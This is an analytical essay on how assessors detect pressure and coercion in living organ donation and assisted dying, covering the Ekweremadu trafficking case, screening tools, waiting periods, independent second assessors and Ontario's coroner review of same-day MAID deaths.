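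The assessor's report must give reasons as well as a conclusion. The regulator rejects a report as inadequate if the assessor writes only that she found no evidence of duress and that the donor is acting voluntarily. In the regulator's example of a good report, the assessor records that the donor contacted the hospital herself, that she finds it upsetting to watch her sister on dialysis, and that both sisters denied any pressure when asked. This is better because someone else can check the reasoning, but most of the evidence is still what the sisters said, and a pair who had prepared their answers well could supply all of it.

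### Warning signs

The regulator tells assessors to look for these signs of trafficking:

- The donor is withdrawn or submissive, or afraid to speak to anyone in authority.
- The donor is vague or inconsistent about where they live or work.
- The donor looks physically neglected.
- The donor has no official identification, somebody else is holding it, or it looks suspicious.
- The donor seems to have had instructions or coaching.
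- The donor lets others answer, or a companion seems controlling and insists on speaking for them.
- The donor seems to feel bound by a debt or depends on someone.
- The donor and recipient differ greatly in age, wealth or education.

None of these proves anything. A wide age gap, for instance, is normal when a parent donates to a child. The list is also a poor guide to ordinary family pressure. The man threatened by his father has his own passport, a job and an education much like his sister's. The assessor would find only his dependence on his father, and would have to ask who owned his flat to find that.

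If the assessor notices a sign of pressure, she should question the donor further without sounding judgemental and reassure them that it is safe to speak. Afterwards she tells the regulator and the hospital's living donor coordinator, who can involve the safeguarding team if someone's welfare is at risk. Otherwise, her findings stay between her and the regulator. The regulator decides the case. It can ask for more detail or a second interview, and approves a donation only if it is satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the legal conditions are met. Under its guidance, pressure does not automatically invalidate consent, but consent is invalid if the donor is going ahead only because of the pressure. Donors who mainly put pressure on themselves will probably still be approved, but the assessor should ask about that pressure because the conversation may reveal that someone else contributed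 to it.

If a donor tells the assessor that they want to stop, the assessor helps them tell the transplant team, and the clinician withdraws the referral.

### The Ekweremadu case

A prosecution in London shows how such interviews can fail and still prevent an operation. In February 2022 a 21-year-old street trader from Lagos came to London, where a Nigerian senator, Ike Ekweremadu, wanted him to give a kidney to his daughter. The fullest official account is the judge's *R v Obeta and others sentencing remarks* (Johnson, 2023), which refer to the young man as C. He had left school at 15 and earned about £7 a day. Obinna Obeta, a doctor, obtained C's visa by claiming, with a fabricated affidavit, that C and the senator's daughter were cousins. According to the prosecutors' statement, the CPS's *Senior Nigerian politician jailed over illegal UK organ-harvesting plot* (2023), C was to receive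 £2,400 or £7,000 (investigators found both figures) and the promise of work in the UK. The conspirators kept his passport and coached him in what to tell the hospital.

C spoke little English. The BBC's *Organ harvesting plot* reported during the trial that, according to prosecutors, a medical secretary at the Royal Free Hospital stepped in to interpret when C met a consultant on 24 February. The consultant decided that C was not a suitable donor. Dagens' *He flew to Britain for work, then learned they wanted his kidney*, which summarises a Guardian investigation, adds that C eventually made clear that he did not want to go ahead. The doctor promised him that the family would hear only that he was medically unsuitable.

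The family kept trying, and messages read to the jury suggested that the secretary asked for £1,500, advised the family which cousin story would be most convincing, and agreed to help with "coaching the boy". The secretary interpreted again when C saw a surgeon on 11 March. Afterwards the senator's brother wrote that she had "covered up for him and added the words as much as possible". The surgeon still agreed with the consultant, and the family learned of the refusal on 29 March. The secretary was not on trial, but Johnson said in sentencing that the evidence suggested a corrupt relationship between the family and an interpreter on the hospital's staff.

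The hospital turned C down because his age and ethnicity raised the medical risk and he did not seem mature or motivated enough. Staff did not report him to the safeguarding team or the police as a possible victim of trafficking, despite several signs, including a remote family tie with little evidence behind it, his poor understanding of the process, and his reaction when he learned that he was there to discuss giving a kidney. He went back to the people who controlled him. A kidney specialist then examined him where they were keeping him, and he came to believe that they would take him to Nigeria for the operation. He ran away on 3 May and, after sleeping rough for two nights, went to a police station.

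A jury convicted Obeta, the senator and the senator's wife of conspiracy, and acquitted the daughter. The judge sentenced Obeta to ten years in prison, the senator to nine years and eight months, and his wife to four and a half years. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported in October that the senator was still in prison.

A similar deception had succeeded a year earlier, in 2021, when Obeta himself received a kidney at the Royal Free from a man he falsely called his cousin. Both the clinicians and the regulator's independent assessors believed them. Human Trafficking Search's *There is a level of complacency*, a repost of a newspaper analysis, describes that donor as a 27-year-old street trader whom Obeta had paid. The judge made no finding on whether Obeta had exploited him. C's case never reached the regulator, according to the Human Tissue Authority's *UK conviction for human trafficking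 organ removal offence* (2023), so it was the hospital's doctors who stopped it. Their questions about the operation and C's reasons for donating seem to have exposed gaps in his coaching.

The regulator changed its procedures after the trial. *Living Organ Donation (LOD) update* (Porter and Chohan, 2023), a paper for its board, proposed that translators be independent professionals and that an affidavit alone should no longer prove a relationship. It also set out plans for compulsory refresher training for every assessor and described a new way of flagging high-risk applications. These measures address the methods Obeta used, but they do less for a donor whose real brother is threatening him, because the birth certificates will be genuine.

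### Questionnaires and rating tools

According to Martinelli and colleagues, transplant centres broadly agree on what a psychosocial assessment should cover, but differ in who does it, when, and how long it takes. Standard tools could make the results more comparable.

The Live Donor Assessment Tool, which Brian Iacoviello and colleagues published in 2015, has 29 items in nine areas, including motivation and support. An evaluator scores them from an interview. In the first test, four trained raters scored the records of 99 past donor evaluations. Their scores agreed well and separated candidates with favourable evaluations from those with unfavourable ones. This shows that the tool can reproduce the original evaluators' overall judgement. If those evaluators had failed to notice that a donor was frightened and had judged the donor favourably, a high score would have counted as agreement.

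EPAT, a psychosocial tool for assessing donors, comes from ELPAT, a European network on the ethics, law and psychology of transplantation. It combines existing questionnaires with a semi-structured interview and a checklist of red flags. It covers motivation and decision-making, personal and social resources, mental illness, ethical and legal factors, and how the donor handles information about risk. Emma Massey and colleagues, who published it in 2018, checked that the content covered the right subjects and piloted the new questions. This early validation showed that the questions are relevant and usable, but did not measure how many pressured donors they identify.

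The Decision Making Control Instrument is closer to the subject, because its nine statements measure how far people felt in control of a decision and how far they felt others controlled it. Some of the researchers who wrote with Nelson and Beauchamp on voluntary consent developed it, and they tested it on 219 parents who had recently made a decision about treatment or research for a seriously ill child. Those parents had little reason to hide their answers, whereas a donor who fears his father has a strong reason to, since he would have to admit the threat in writing.

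None of these studies compared the scores with independently established cases of coercion, so they give no sensitivity or false alarm rate for detecting it. The tools are most useful as checklists, because they make assessors less likely to forget to ask about debts or housing. Total scores need more care, because good marks for mental health and family support could hide a credible report of a threat.

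### What donors and assessors report

In the Dutch study, de Groot and colleagues asked 20 kidney donors, "Did you experience social pressure to donate a kidney?" Two (10%) reported pressure from family, five (25%) from doctors, and four (20%) from within themselves. With so few donors, the true rate of family pressure could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 32%.

Donors were probably less frank about relatives because they had to stick their written answers on a board in front of the group. On average, they did this nearly four years after surgery. The researchers had also excluded anonymous donors and people who spoke too little Dutch. The figure for doctors may include persuasion as well as pressure. In the researchers' example, a nephrologist told a donor that the recipient would die without a transplant soon. If that was true, the donor needed to know it, and many theorists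 would call it persuasion. But it could still feel like pressure, which is a reason for someone outside the recipient's medical team to hold the interview.

In a larger American survey of living donors, by Maryam Valapour and colleagues in 2011, a much higher share, about 40%, reported some pressure to donate. A worried look from a sister might count as "some pressure", so the result does not mean that 40% of donors agreed involuntarily. But it does make a donor's denial of any pressure less convincing, and an assessor might do better to ask how much pressure there was and where it came from.

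For *Assessors' decision-making regarding applicant eligibility for Track 2 medical assistance in dying*, Pesut, Thorne and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nine nurse practitioners in four Canadian provinces between April 2024 and March 2025. These assessors broadly agreed on what voluntariness means, but differed in how they judged whether death was reasonably foreseeable and which means of relieving suffering were reasonable. They worried about the risks of finding someone ineligible, and valued being able to discuss hard cases with colleagues.

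Agreement about what voluntariness means is only partly reassuring, because interviews of this kind can't show whether two assessors would reach the same finding about the same patient, or whether either would be right. An assessor who fears what will happen to a patient found ineligible may also hesitate to act on a vague suspicion of pressure.

### The dispute over detection

In January 2025 a committee of the UK Parliament heard evidence on a bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales. *Doctors tell assisted dying committee* (2025), published by Humanists UK, which campaigns for legalisation, quotes two American doctors on coercion. Ryan Spielvogel, from California, said he had never suspected a case. He described getting the family out of the room and questioning patients closely about their reasons, and added, "People are just not that good as actors." Jessica Kaan, from Washington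 State, said she had never felt that a relative was coercing a patient into the decision.

The next day an MP asked two other witnesses whether the practitioners were wrong and, if so, why. Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2025) reproduces their answers. Dr Griffiths replied that coercion would come from the way society treats disabled people, and that patients could seek out doctors who were sympathetic to assisted dying. Chelsea Roff pointed to clinicians who tell patients with eating disorders that they are untreatable. Both described influences that a doctor could overlook even in a private interview, but neither addressed the narrower claim that doctors rarely meet relatives who push a patient towards death.

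Supporters also point to training. In *The Australian experience of safeguarding in assisted dying*, law professor Ben White explains that all six Australian states require doctors who assess eligibility to complete government-approved training and score at least 90% on a test. He writes that the course teaches them to speak with the person alone and explore their motives. Doctors who pass have learned the material, but they would not necessarily catch 90% of coerced patients.

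Donaldson and colleagues, who oppose legalisation in Scotland, reply that Victoria's online module takes six to eight hours, of which only about five minutes concern coercion. They don't say who made this estimate, so it should not be treated as official. The estimate is compatible with White's account, which doesn't say how long the teaching on coercion lasts.

Their better evidence is a Scottish Government survey from 2019–20, in which only 10% of people who had experienced domestic abuse had told a doctor about it, and almost a third had told nobody. Victims may be ashamed, frightened or loyal to the abuser, or may no longer see the behaviour as abuse. The survey did not measure what people say when a trained assessor sees them alone and asks directly, so the 10% is not an estimate of the share of abuse cases an assessor would detect. It is still a good reason not to treat silence as proof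 that nothing is wrong.

The American doctors' testimony has some weight. If relatives often pushed patients towards assisted dying in crude ways, doctors who had seen many patients would probably have noticed a few cases. The testimony is much weaker evidence about rare or skilful coercion, because a doctor who misses a case will remember it as a free request. Obeta's donor acted well enough to pass assessment in 2021, but C did not in 2022. Measuring how well assessors detect coercion would require a study in which they interviewed people whose situation the researchers already knew, and neither side cites one.

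Both doctors also said that families more often try to prevent an assisted death. Of the 692 withdrawn requests Health Canada counted in 2024, 55 were withdrawn because people important to the patient did not support MAID. Some of these patients may have been persuaded, and others may have given in to threats. The law does not require anyone to find out which, because a withdrawal takes effect whatever the reason. An assessor can still ask the patient, while relatives are out of the room, whether anybody is trying to stop her and what would happen at home if she went ahead.

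## Asking again after an interval

An interview shows what a person wants on one day. Many assisted dying laws therefore require the person to ask again later, and some transplant programmes leave time between a donor's consent and the operation. If the first request or offer came from a bad night, a frightening scan result or a rush of generosity, the person may not repeat it.

Asking again is much less useful for detecting steady pressure. The man whose father will dismiss and evict him unless he donates will face the same threat in two weeks. Waiting does not correct a false belief either. If a daughter has convinced her father that no nursing home would take him, he will probably still believe it at the second request. In experiments, people's beliefs have stayed changed for weeks after conversations with AI systems.

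Waiting can also make it harder to back out. By the second request, relatives may have booked flights or a surgeon may have reserved an operating theatre. Someone who was unsure may say yes again because other people have already acted on the first yes. But an interval also gives a frightened person time to confide in a friend or a nurse, although assisted dying laws rarely require anyone to arrange that conversation.

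### A worked example with 1,000 requests

Suppose 1,000 people ask for an assisted death: 800 have a settled wish, 150 have a wish that will pass, and 50 are under steady pressure from someone else. After an interval, 98% of those with a settled wish ask again, as do 50% of those with a passing wish and 95% of those under pressure. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

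| Group | First request | Repeat the request | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 800 | 784 | 80% | 86.5% |
| Passing | 150 | 75 | 15% | 8.3% |
| Steadily pressured | 50 | 47.5 | 5% | 5.2% |
| Total | 1,000 | 906.5 | 100% | 100% |

The interval works well against passing wishes, stopping 75 of them, but it stops only two or three of the 50 pressured requests. Its sensitivity to pressure (the share of pressured cases it catches) is 5%. The pressured share of the remaining requests rises slightly because the other groups drop out faster. The interval also stops 16 people with a settled wish, who may have been too ill or tired to go through the process again.

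With these figures, the pressured share would fall only if fewer than about 90% of pressured people repeated their request. Suppose a nurse used the interval to talk to each person alone, and this lowered the repeat rate among pressured people to 60%. Pressured people would then make 30 of the 889 repeated requests, or 3.4%. What somebody does during the interval matters more for guarding against pressure than how long the interval lasts. An assessor who meets a patient after the wait has no reason to be less alert to pressure than one who met the patient before it.

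### How much wishes change

The best-known measurements come from Harvey Chochinov and colleagues' *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill* (1999). In the study, 168 cancer patients in palliative care marked their will to live twice a day on a 100-millimetre line. The median change was less than 10 millimetres over every interval the researchers examined, but each patient's largest change averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours, 49 over a week and 68 over 30 days. Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general wellbeing were the best predictors of will to live, and their relative importance changed over time.

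These patients were steady most of the time, with occasional large swings. The largest swings deserve somewhat less weight, because the largest of many readings will always exceed the typical one. Having a weak will to live is also not the same as asking to die. Only 168 of the 585 people admitted were well enough and willing to take part, and the others may have been more changeable or less so.

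Ezekiel Emanuel, Diane Fairclough and Linda Emanuel asked more directly about assisted death in *Attitudes and Desires Related to Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide* (2000). They interviewed 988 terminally ill Americans, of whom about 60% supported euthanasia or assisted suicide in a hypothetical case and 10.6% had seriously considered it for themselves. When the researchers interviewed the survivors again some months later, about half of those who had considered it were no longer doing so, and almost as many others had begun to. Patients with depressive symptoms, pain or heavy care needs were more likely to be considering it.

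Considering an assisted death is a much smaller commitment than asking a doctor for one, and people who have signed a request are probably less likely to change their minds. The 50% repeat rate for passing wishes in the worked example is not Emanuel's finding, though the numbers happen to match. Emanuel's group measured change over months, while most laws set an interval of days.

Neither study shows how long a legal waiting period should be, but Chochinov's offers some guidance on how to ask. If a patient's will to live can change by a third of the scale in half a day, two requests 15 days apart could both fall on bad days. Several shorter conversations at different times of day would be more likely to reach the patient at a good time. An assessor can also treat the breathlessness or the depression first and then see whether the patient still makes the request.

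### How legislators chose the interval

Oregon's law, in force since 1997, set a 15-day wait between the two oral requests. Some patients died during the wait or became unable to swallow the drug, and since 2020 doctors have been able to waive it for anyone likely to die before it ends. In recent years they have waived it for roughly a quarter of the patients who received a prescription. Doctors often misjudge how long a dying patient has left, so a patient who will die within the 15 days can miss out on the waiver because her doctor expects her to live longer.

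California copied the 15-day wait between requests in 2016 and cut it to 48 hours from January 2022. Supporters argued that people who had already found a willing doctor and met the criteria were dying before they could complete the process. The same amendment abolished a form on which patients had to confirm their decision shortly before taking the drug, which would have provided the most recent written evidence of their wish.

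According to the state's annual reports, 772 people received prescriptions in 2021 and 1,270 in 2022. Part of that rise probably came from patients who would previously have died waiting. Some may have come from people who would have changed their minds in the second week, and some from growing awareness of the law. The totals don't show how large each group was, which matters most in judging the change.

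Victoria's 2017 law required nine days between the first and final requests, with an exception for people likely to die sooner. The final request also had to come at least a day after the second doctor's assessment. The stated purpose was to show that the request was "enduring", which the doctor had to confirm. New South Wales later chose five days, and the reforms before Victoria's parliament in 2025 would have reduced its wait to five as well. Legislators in both states agreed that the wish must be shown to be enduring but differed over how many days that takes, and no study of repeat requests supports choosing nine days over five.

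Canada went furthest in removing the waiting period for dying patients. The government's 2016 bill proposed 15 days between the signed request and the death, which Parliament reduced to 10. Practitioners could shorten the wait if the person was about to die or lose capacity. In 2021 Parliament abolished it for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable (Track 1). Practitioners had told the government that patients had usually made up their minds well before signing, and that some refused pain relief during the 10 days because they feared losing the capacity to confirm their consent. The Canadian Nurses Association welcomed the removal in its evidence to Parliament (reproduced on openparliament.ca).

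That argument is strong for someone who has discussed MAID with her doctor for months before signing the form, but much weaker for someone who first raises the subject on Monday and signs that afternoon. The 10-day wait applied equally to both because it legally began at the signature. An interval that ran from the first recorded conversation would not have delayed the first patient and would still have given the second one time to think.

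The 90 days for people who are not close to death (Track 2) have a different purpose. Health Canada describes the extra safeguards as a way to "dedicate sufficient time and expertise to assessment". The person does not have to make a second formal request in that time. Belgium similarly requires a month between the written request and euthanasia only for patients who are not expected to die soon.

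An assessment period helps only if practitioners use it to assess the patient. In *Track 2 MAiD*, a report to British Columbia's health ministry, Pesut (2025) wrote that the 90 days "are, and should be, labour intensive". Practitioners regarded these assessments as morally weighty and legally risky, and the province's fees did not cover the time good practice required. Pesut recommended changing the fees. Otherwise practitioners have a financial reason to do less during the 90 days, and a patient could spend most of the period waiting without being assessed.

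### Deaths and withdrawals before the procedure

Any interval mainly burdens people who are close to death. In reports for 2024, 4,017 people in Canada died of another cause after requesting MAID, and 752 of them died before both assessments were complete. Practitioners could give more than one reason for each case, so this group overlaps with the 353 people who asked or were referred too late. The median time from request to death was seven days for the 752 and four days for the 353.

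Hardly any of these people were waiting for a legal interval to end, because Track 1 has none and only 64 of the 4,017 had reached Track 2. Most were waiting for assessors or had asked when almost no time was left. But the medians show that many would die before the end of a fixed interval if Parliament brought one back without exceptions. About half of the 752 died within a week of asking, so they could not have completed even Victoria's nine-day interval.

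Some of the people who died before receiving an assisted death had lost nothing by not having one. The largest group, 1,661 people, never chose a date, and they lived for a median of 45 days after the request. Health Canada points to studies in which approval itself relieved patients' distress by giving them a sense of control, whether or not they used it. For these patients, repeating the request may only mean that they want to keep the option open. When a patient says yes again, the assessor should ask whether she wants to die soon or wants to know that she could. Another 107 people lost capacity without having signed a waiver of final consent.

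Withdrawals are rarer, at 692 requests, or about 3% of the total. The reasons given suggest that most did not result from time alone. In 315 cases the person had accepted another way of relieving their suffering, most often medication, and in 196 cases the person learned more about MAID and decided against it. Fewer of these people might have withdrawn after an interval without treatment or conversation. Practitioners also gave "other" as a reason in 227 cases, which does not show what changed the person's mind.

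Sixty-eight people withdrew immediately before the procedure and 16,499 went ahead, so about 4 in every 1,000 who reached that point withdrew. Nearly everyone who gets that far may have a settled wish, which would fit the earlier losses from death, refusal and withdrawal. It may also be very hard to say no with the family round the bed and the practitioner holding the syringe. The count does not measure how many people wanted to stop but went ahead. Practitioners can make it easier to say no by asking the last question in private and saying that nobody will mind a postponement.

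The final question takes almost no time compared with a two-week wait, and some of the 68 might have died if nobody had asked it. But the rule also led Audrey Parker, a Nova Scotian with advanced breast cancer, to receive MAID in November 2018, which she said publicly was earlier than she wanted. She had hoped to live until Christmas, but the cancer had reached her brain and she feared losing the capacity to confirm her consent. Parliament created the waiver of final consent partly in response to her case. For people who sign a waiver, the last reliable check on their wishes may come weeks before they die.

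### Same-day and next-day deaths in Ontario

Track 1 has no minimum interval, so a patient can ask for MAID and die on the same day. The chief coroner reviews every MAID death in Ontario, and his office has produced two different counts of the deaths that came soonest after a request. Its *2023 Medical Assistance in Dying (MAiD) Review Team Annual Report* lists 54 requests in 2023 for assessment and provision on the same day, and 154 deaths on the day after the request.

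The more widely quoted figure of 65 same-day deaths comes from a later report by the coroner's MAiD Death Review Committee, *Navigating Complex Issues within Same Day and Next Day MAiD Provisions*. *Woman killed by euthanasia wanted palliative care* (Schadenberg, 2026) quotes the passage, which gives 65 same-day deaths (1.4% of Track 1) and the same 154 next-day deaths (3.4%), or 219 in total. Schadenberg directs the Euthanasia Prevention Coalition, which campaigns against assisted dying, but the committee's percentages are consistent with the total number of deaths in the annual report.

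The two same-day figures may count slightly different things. The lower one covers people who were assessed and died within a single day, so it could leave out patients who saw an assessor before making the formal request. On either count, between 4% and 5% of Ontario's Track 1 deaths occurred on the day of the request or the day after.

When the gap was short, the practitioners could observe the patient's wish for a day or two at most. For evidence that it was settled, they had to rely on the medical notes or on what the patient or family said about earlier weeks. A short gap does not prove that the decision was hasty, because the patient may have begun to think about MAID before formally requesting it. In about 2% of Ontario's Track 1 cases, the patient had made a previous request.

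The review committee had 16 members from medicine, psychiatry, nursing, social work, law and ethics, as well as a member of the public, and they disagreed about what pace was too fast. According to The Christian Post's *Woman euthanized against her will in Canada after her husband's request*, the committee accepted that urgent cases can justify a same-day death, but held that these should be rare and meet every legal criterion. Most same-day deaths involved people with terminal cancer who had access to palliative care. Zeale's *Physician warns patients being rushed to euthanasia through MAiD program* reports that most members thought the practitioners had taken too little time in the case of Mrs B, whose husband was exhausted from caring for her.

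The case of Mr C, a man in his seventies with cancer, which Western Standard describes, illustrates the disagreement. He asked for MAID five days after entering hospital, then deteriorated quickly and became delirious. Some members thought he needed hours without sedation, rather than 45 minutes, before anyone judged his consent. They also recognised that those hours could add to his suffering. His case is mainly about capacity, but every interval near the end of life involves the same trade-off between getting better evidence of consent and prolonging distress.

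Coelho (2025), a family doctor who sat on the committee and has criticised Canada's MAID system, drew a harsher conclusion. Same-day and next-day deaths were most frequent in western Ontario, and she suspected that some practitioners there were inclined to approve patients quickly. The coroner's figures are consistent with this suspicion but do not confirm it. In 2023 the average Ontario provider handled about 10 Track 1 deaths, compared with 23 per provider in the Middlesex-London health unit and 27 in Windsor-Essex, both in the south-west of the province. A few busy practitioners may be approving patients too quickly, or they may be experienced and available at short notice, which would shorten the time between request and death for patients who had decided long before. Distinguishing between these explanations would require reading the files to find out how long each patient had wanted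 an assisted death.

The committee's cases cannot settle the question either. The Office of the Chief Coroner says in its *MAiD Death Review Committee (MDRC) Report 2024* (2024) that its staff choose cases that will generate discussion. These cases do not represent most MAID deaths, although the themes they raise are "not uncommon". Future reviews may contain less open disagreement. Western Standard's *Ontario moves to 'diversify' MAiD committee with pro-MAiD members* reports plans in 2026 to cut the committee to eight members. Trudo Lemmens, a law professor and former member, said the coroner's office gave the lack of consensus as one reason.

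### Donors who decide at once

Living donors usually have an interval whether or not the law sets one, because the medical tests take weeks, but it may come too late to affect their decision. In *Kidney Donors* (1970), the psychiatrists Carl Fellner and John Marshall reported that most of the donors they interviewed had decided immediately, often during the telephone call when they first heard that a relative needed a kidney. They had not yet met the transplant team or heard about the risks. The doctors' later explanations seldom changed their decisions, and Fellner and Marshall called informed consent in this setting a "myth".

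The study was small, and a donor who hesitated for a week could easily remember, after the operation, having known at once. The sample also provides little evidence about relatives who never volunteered, or who volunteered and later withdrew. Still, the finding is plausible given how people feel about a brother or a child, and some donors in more recent interviews also expressed unease about how fast things had gone.

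A mother who agrees to donate a kidney to her child before the doctor finishes asking may be deciding freely, so a quick answer is a poor sign of pressure in donation. The problem is that she agreed before she knew what she was agreeing to. If she then treats the explanation of surgical deaths and later kidney disease as a formality, her signed consent form is weak evidence that she weighed those risks.

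During the waiting time, an assessor can ask the donor what she has learned since the first call and what would make her stop, rather than whether she still agrees, which invites her to repeat herself. A donor who cannot name any risk that would matter to her may not have considered the operation, or she may be willing to accept every risk for her child. The assessor needs to ask a follow-up question before drawing a conclusion.

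New York introduced a period of reflection between consent and surgery for liver donors after Mike Hurewitz died at Mount Sinai Hospital in Manhattan in January 2002, three days after giving part of his liver to his brother. A state committee, whose reforms also led to the donor advocate role, recommended the pause, which is usually reported as two weeks. State investigators blamed his death on poor care after the operation, so a pause would not have saved him. The argument for the pause is that giving part of a liver is considerably more dangerous than giving a kidney.

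A recipient with slowly worsening liver disease can manage a two-week wait, but a patient with sudden liver failure can die within days. The family then has the most reason to press the donor, who has the least time to think. A programme that waives the pause in these emergencies loses its protection in the cases most like the telephone calls Fellner and Marshall described. It can still speak with the donor twice, even a few hours apart, and hold the second conversation in private.

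When the pause begins matters as well as how long it lasts. If it begins after the family has heard that the donor is a match, a donor who changes her mind will disappoint people who have begun to plan around the operation. A hospital can instead give the test results to the donor alone, wait a few days, and ask her again before anyone tells the recipient. She will then know the risks and whether she can donate, and nobody else will yet be counting on her answer.

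## Using a second, independent assessor

A frightened person who is asked the same question twice usually gives the same answer, especially if the same clinician asks. Canada, the Netherlands and Victoria therefore require a second clinician to examine each request for assisted dying. The second clinician may notice something the first missed, or be harder for a determined relative to persuade. How much a second opinion adds depends on how independent it is, and independence can mean several things.

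### Five kinds of independence

- Neither assessor supervises, employs or trains the other. A junior doctor who contradicts her supervisor may worry about her next reference.
- Neither has a financial tie to the other or anything to gain from the death. Two partners in one practice share its income and have a reason to stay on good terms.
- The second assessor has never treated the patient, and so has no settled view of the patient or the family.
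- The second assessor does not know what the first concluded. Someone who has just read "no concerns about pressure" will probably look less hard for pressure.
- The first assessor does not choose the second. A doctor who picks her own checker can pick one who seldom disagrees with her.

The first two have few drawbacks, but barring assessors who have already treated the patient excludes doctors who may know the patient's circumstances. A family doctor of twenty years may know that the patient's son controls the bank account, which a stranger could easily miss in an hour.

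Under Canada's Criminal Code, an independent assessor can't supervise the other assessor or know or believe that they will benefit from the patient's death. The Code doesn't expressly exclude a doctor who has treated the patient, unless that doctor knows or believes that the connection would affect their objectivity. It also doesn't stop the provider from choosing the other assessor or telling them what the provider found.

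Dutch law requires a doctor to consult at least one independent physician before providing an assisted death. That physician must see the patient and give a written opinion. The review committees that examine each death afterwards consider the physician independent only if the two doctors have no personal, working or financial ties and the physician is not treating the patient. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Annual Report 2017* (2021) lists one breach in which the doctor did not properly consult an independent physician, and another in which the doctor did not arrange the extra consultation required for a psychiatric patient.

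Victoria's 2017 Act relies mainly on qualifications and has no test of independence as detailed as Canada's. Both doctors must complete approved training, and at least one must have experience of the patient's disease. The coordinating doctor refers the patient to a consulting doctor only after finding the patient eligible, so the consulting doctor knows from the referral what the first opinion was.

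None of these laws requires the second assessor to work without knowing the first assessor's opinion. In some breast screening programmes, two radiologists each read a scan without knowing the other's opinion. This is harder to arrange for an interview, because the patient may well mention that another doctor has already agreed. Still, the second assessor could interview the patient before reading the first assessor's conclusions, at no extra cost.

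### The Dutch consultation service

In 1999 the Royal Dutch Medical Association set up SCEN (Support and Consultation on Euthanasia in the Netherlands), a service of trained consultants. A doctor who receives a euthanasia request contacts the service and normally gets the consultant on duty rather than choosing one. The consultant reads the notes, talks to the doctor, visits the patient and writes a report on whether the request meets the legal criteria. The report is not binding, but a doctor who goes ahead against it has to justify that to the review committee after the death.

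Doctors' reports give some idea of how independent the consultants were. In a sample of 158 reported deaths, *Reporting of euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide in the Netherlands* found that 85% involved a SCEN consultant. In 80%, nobody the doctor consulted had been involved in the patient's care, and in another 18%, one consultant had been involved and another had not. But 21% of the doctors described the consultant as a colleague they knew. That is hard to avoid in a small country where the same doctors cover the same district, and it would not break a rule against the two doctors working for each other.

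Surveys of SCEN consultants suggest that they judge the criteria unmet in very roughly one consultation in five. Many of these judgments mean "not yet", for instance because the patient's suffering is not unbearable at the time of the visit, and the consultant may come back later and agree. The figure shows that consultants do disagree with the doctors who call them, but because it covers every criterion, it doesn't show how often they find that a patient is under pressure.

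*Obligatory consultation of an independent physician on euthanasia requests in the Netherlands* (Brinkman-Stoppelenburg, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2014) found that consultants were more likely to judge the criteria unmet when the patient's suffering was psychological. The consultants' own characteristics made no clear difference. In a Dutch version of the paper, Brinkman-Stoppelenburg and colleagues list these characteristics as sex, background, experience, training and whether the consultant also advised on palliative care.

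This uniformity is good for fairness, since a patient's chances do not seem to depend on which consultant is on duty. But if any two consultants would judge a case alike, a second one will seldom catch what the first has missed.

*Support and consultation for euthanasia* (Buiting, Willems and colleagues, 2011) compared good consultations with less satisfactory ones and concluded that the service needed clearer guidance on when to call the consultant, and more training in law and palliative care. Timing matters a good deal for assessing voluntariness, because a consultant who arrives when the patient can barely speak cannot ask them what happened at home, even if the notes are enough to confirm the diagnosis.

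### Disagreement in Dutch psychiatric cases

The Dutch apply stricter rules when the suffering comes from a psychiatric disorder. *Case report*, which describes a Dutch patient who donated organs after euthanasia for psychiatric suffering, traces these rules to a 1994 Supreme Court ruling. A psychiatrist with expertise in the patient's condition must now also give an opinion, partly to assess whether the patient is competent to decide.

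Scott Kim, Raymond De Vries and John Peteet examined 66 of these deaths in *Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide of Patients With Psychiatric Disorders in the Netherlands 2011 to 2014* (2016), using summaries that the review committees had put online. Most of the patients had seen several doctors, but in 16 cases (24%) the consultants disagreed, and in 7 (11%) no independent psychiatrist had given an opinion. Eighteen patients (27%) died with the help of a doctor who was new to them. The review committees found a breach of the rules in only one case.

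The sample consists entirely of people who received an assisted death, so it excludes cases in which an objection stopped the process, and the 24% does not prove that doctors ignored objections. As Bosma, Mink and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Dutch practice of euthanasia and assisted suicide*, the committees publish only a selection of cases, so the summaries are not a random sample either. The disagreements were also more about matters such as competence and remaining treatments than about pressure from other people. The study does show that trained doctors who look at the same patient can reach opposite conclusions, and that a death can still follow, so the rules need to specify what happens after a disagreement.

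### The case of Mrs B

The best-documented example comes from Ontario, where the chief coroner's review committee published a case history that Schadenberg reproduces. Mrs B, who was in her eighties, had heart bypass surgery. Her wound reopened, she developed a bone infection and respiratory failure, and she needed further operations. As her health declined, she chose palliative care at home, with a palliative team, equipment and visiting support workers. Her husband looked after her.

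Mrs B reportedly told her family that she wanted MAID, and her husband called a referral service the same day. A practitioner assessed her the next day. She told this first assessor that she wanted to withdraw her request because of her personal and religious values, and that she would rather have palliative care in a hospital or hospice, with sedation if she needed it.

The following morning she went to the emergency department. Staff noted that her husband was burnt out from caring for her, found her condition stable and sent her home. Her palliative care doctor asked for an inpatient hospice bed because of the strain on her husband. The hospice refused because she did not meet its end-of-life criteria, and the couple were offered an application for long-term care instead.

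That same day her husband contacted the provincial MAID coordination service and asked for an urgent assessment. A second assessor, apparently also the provider, found her eligible. When contacted, the first assessor questioned the urgency, pointed to the drastic change in what Mrs B wanted and asked for a fuller evaluation. The first assessor also raised possible coercion or undue influence because of the husband's exhaustion, and asked to see Mrs B again the next day.

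The provider refused, saying that her clinical condition required MAID urgently. The coordination service then found a third assessor, who saw Mrs B by video and agreed that she was eligible, and Mrs B died that evening.

### What the committee concluded

The committee advises on practice and does not decide whether anyone broke the law. According to Catholic Conscience's *MDRC 2024-4*, it did not seek consensus or count votes, and used only words such as "few", "some" and "most" to show how many members held a view. The full report is public, but news sites and groups opposed to assisted dying have quoted it widely, and their choice of passages may be one-sided.

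Members disagreed most clearly about speed. Western Standard's *Woman given MAiD 'against her will' because her husband had 'caregiver burnout'* quotes some members as holding that "urgency is not a required consideration to inform the MAiD process." They had a point about the law, since a Track 1 patient can receive MAiD without being expected to die within days. But most members were concerned that both assessments and the death took place on one day when her circumstances were so complicated and nothing in her medical condition required it. Some also doubted that the second and third assessors had taken enough time or care to establish her eligibility.

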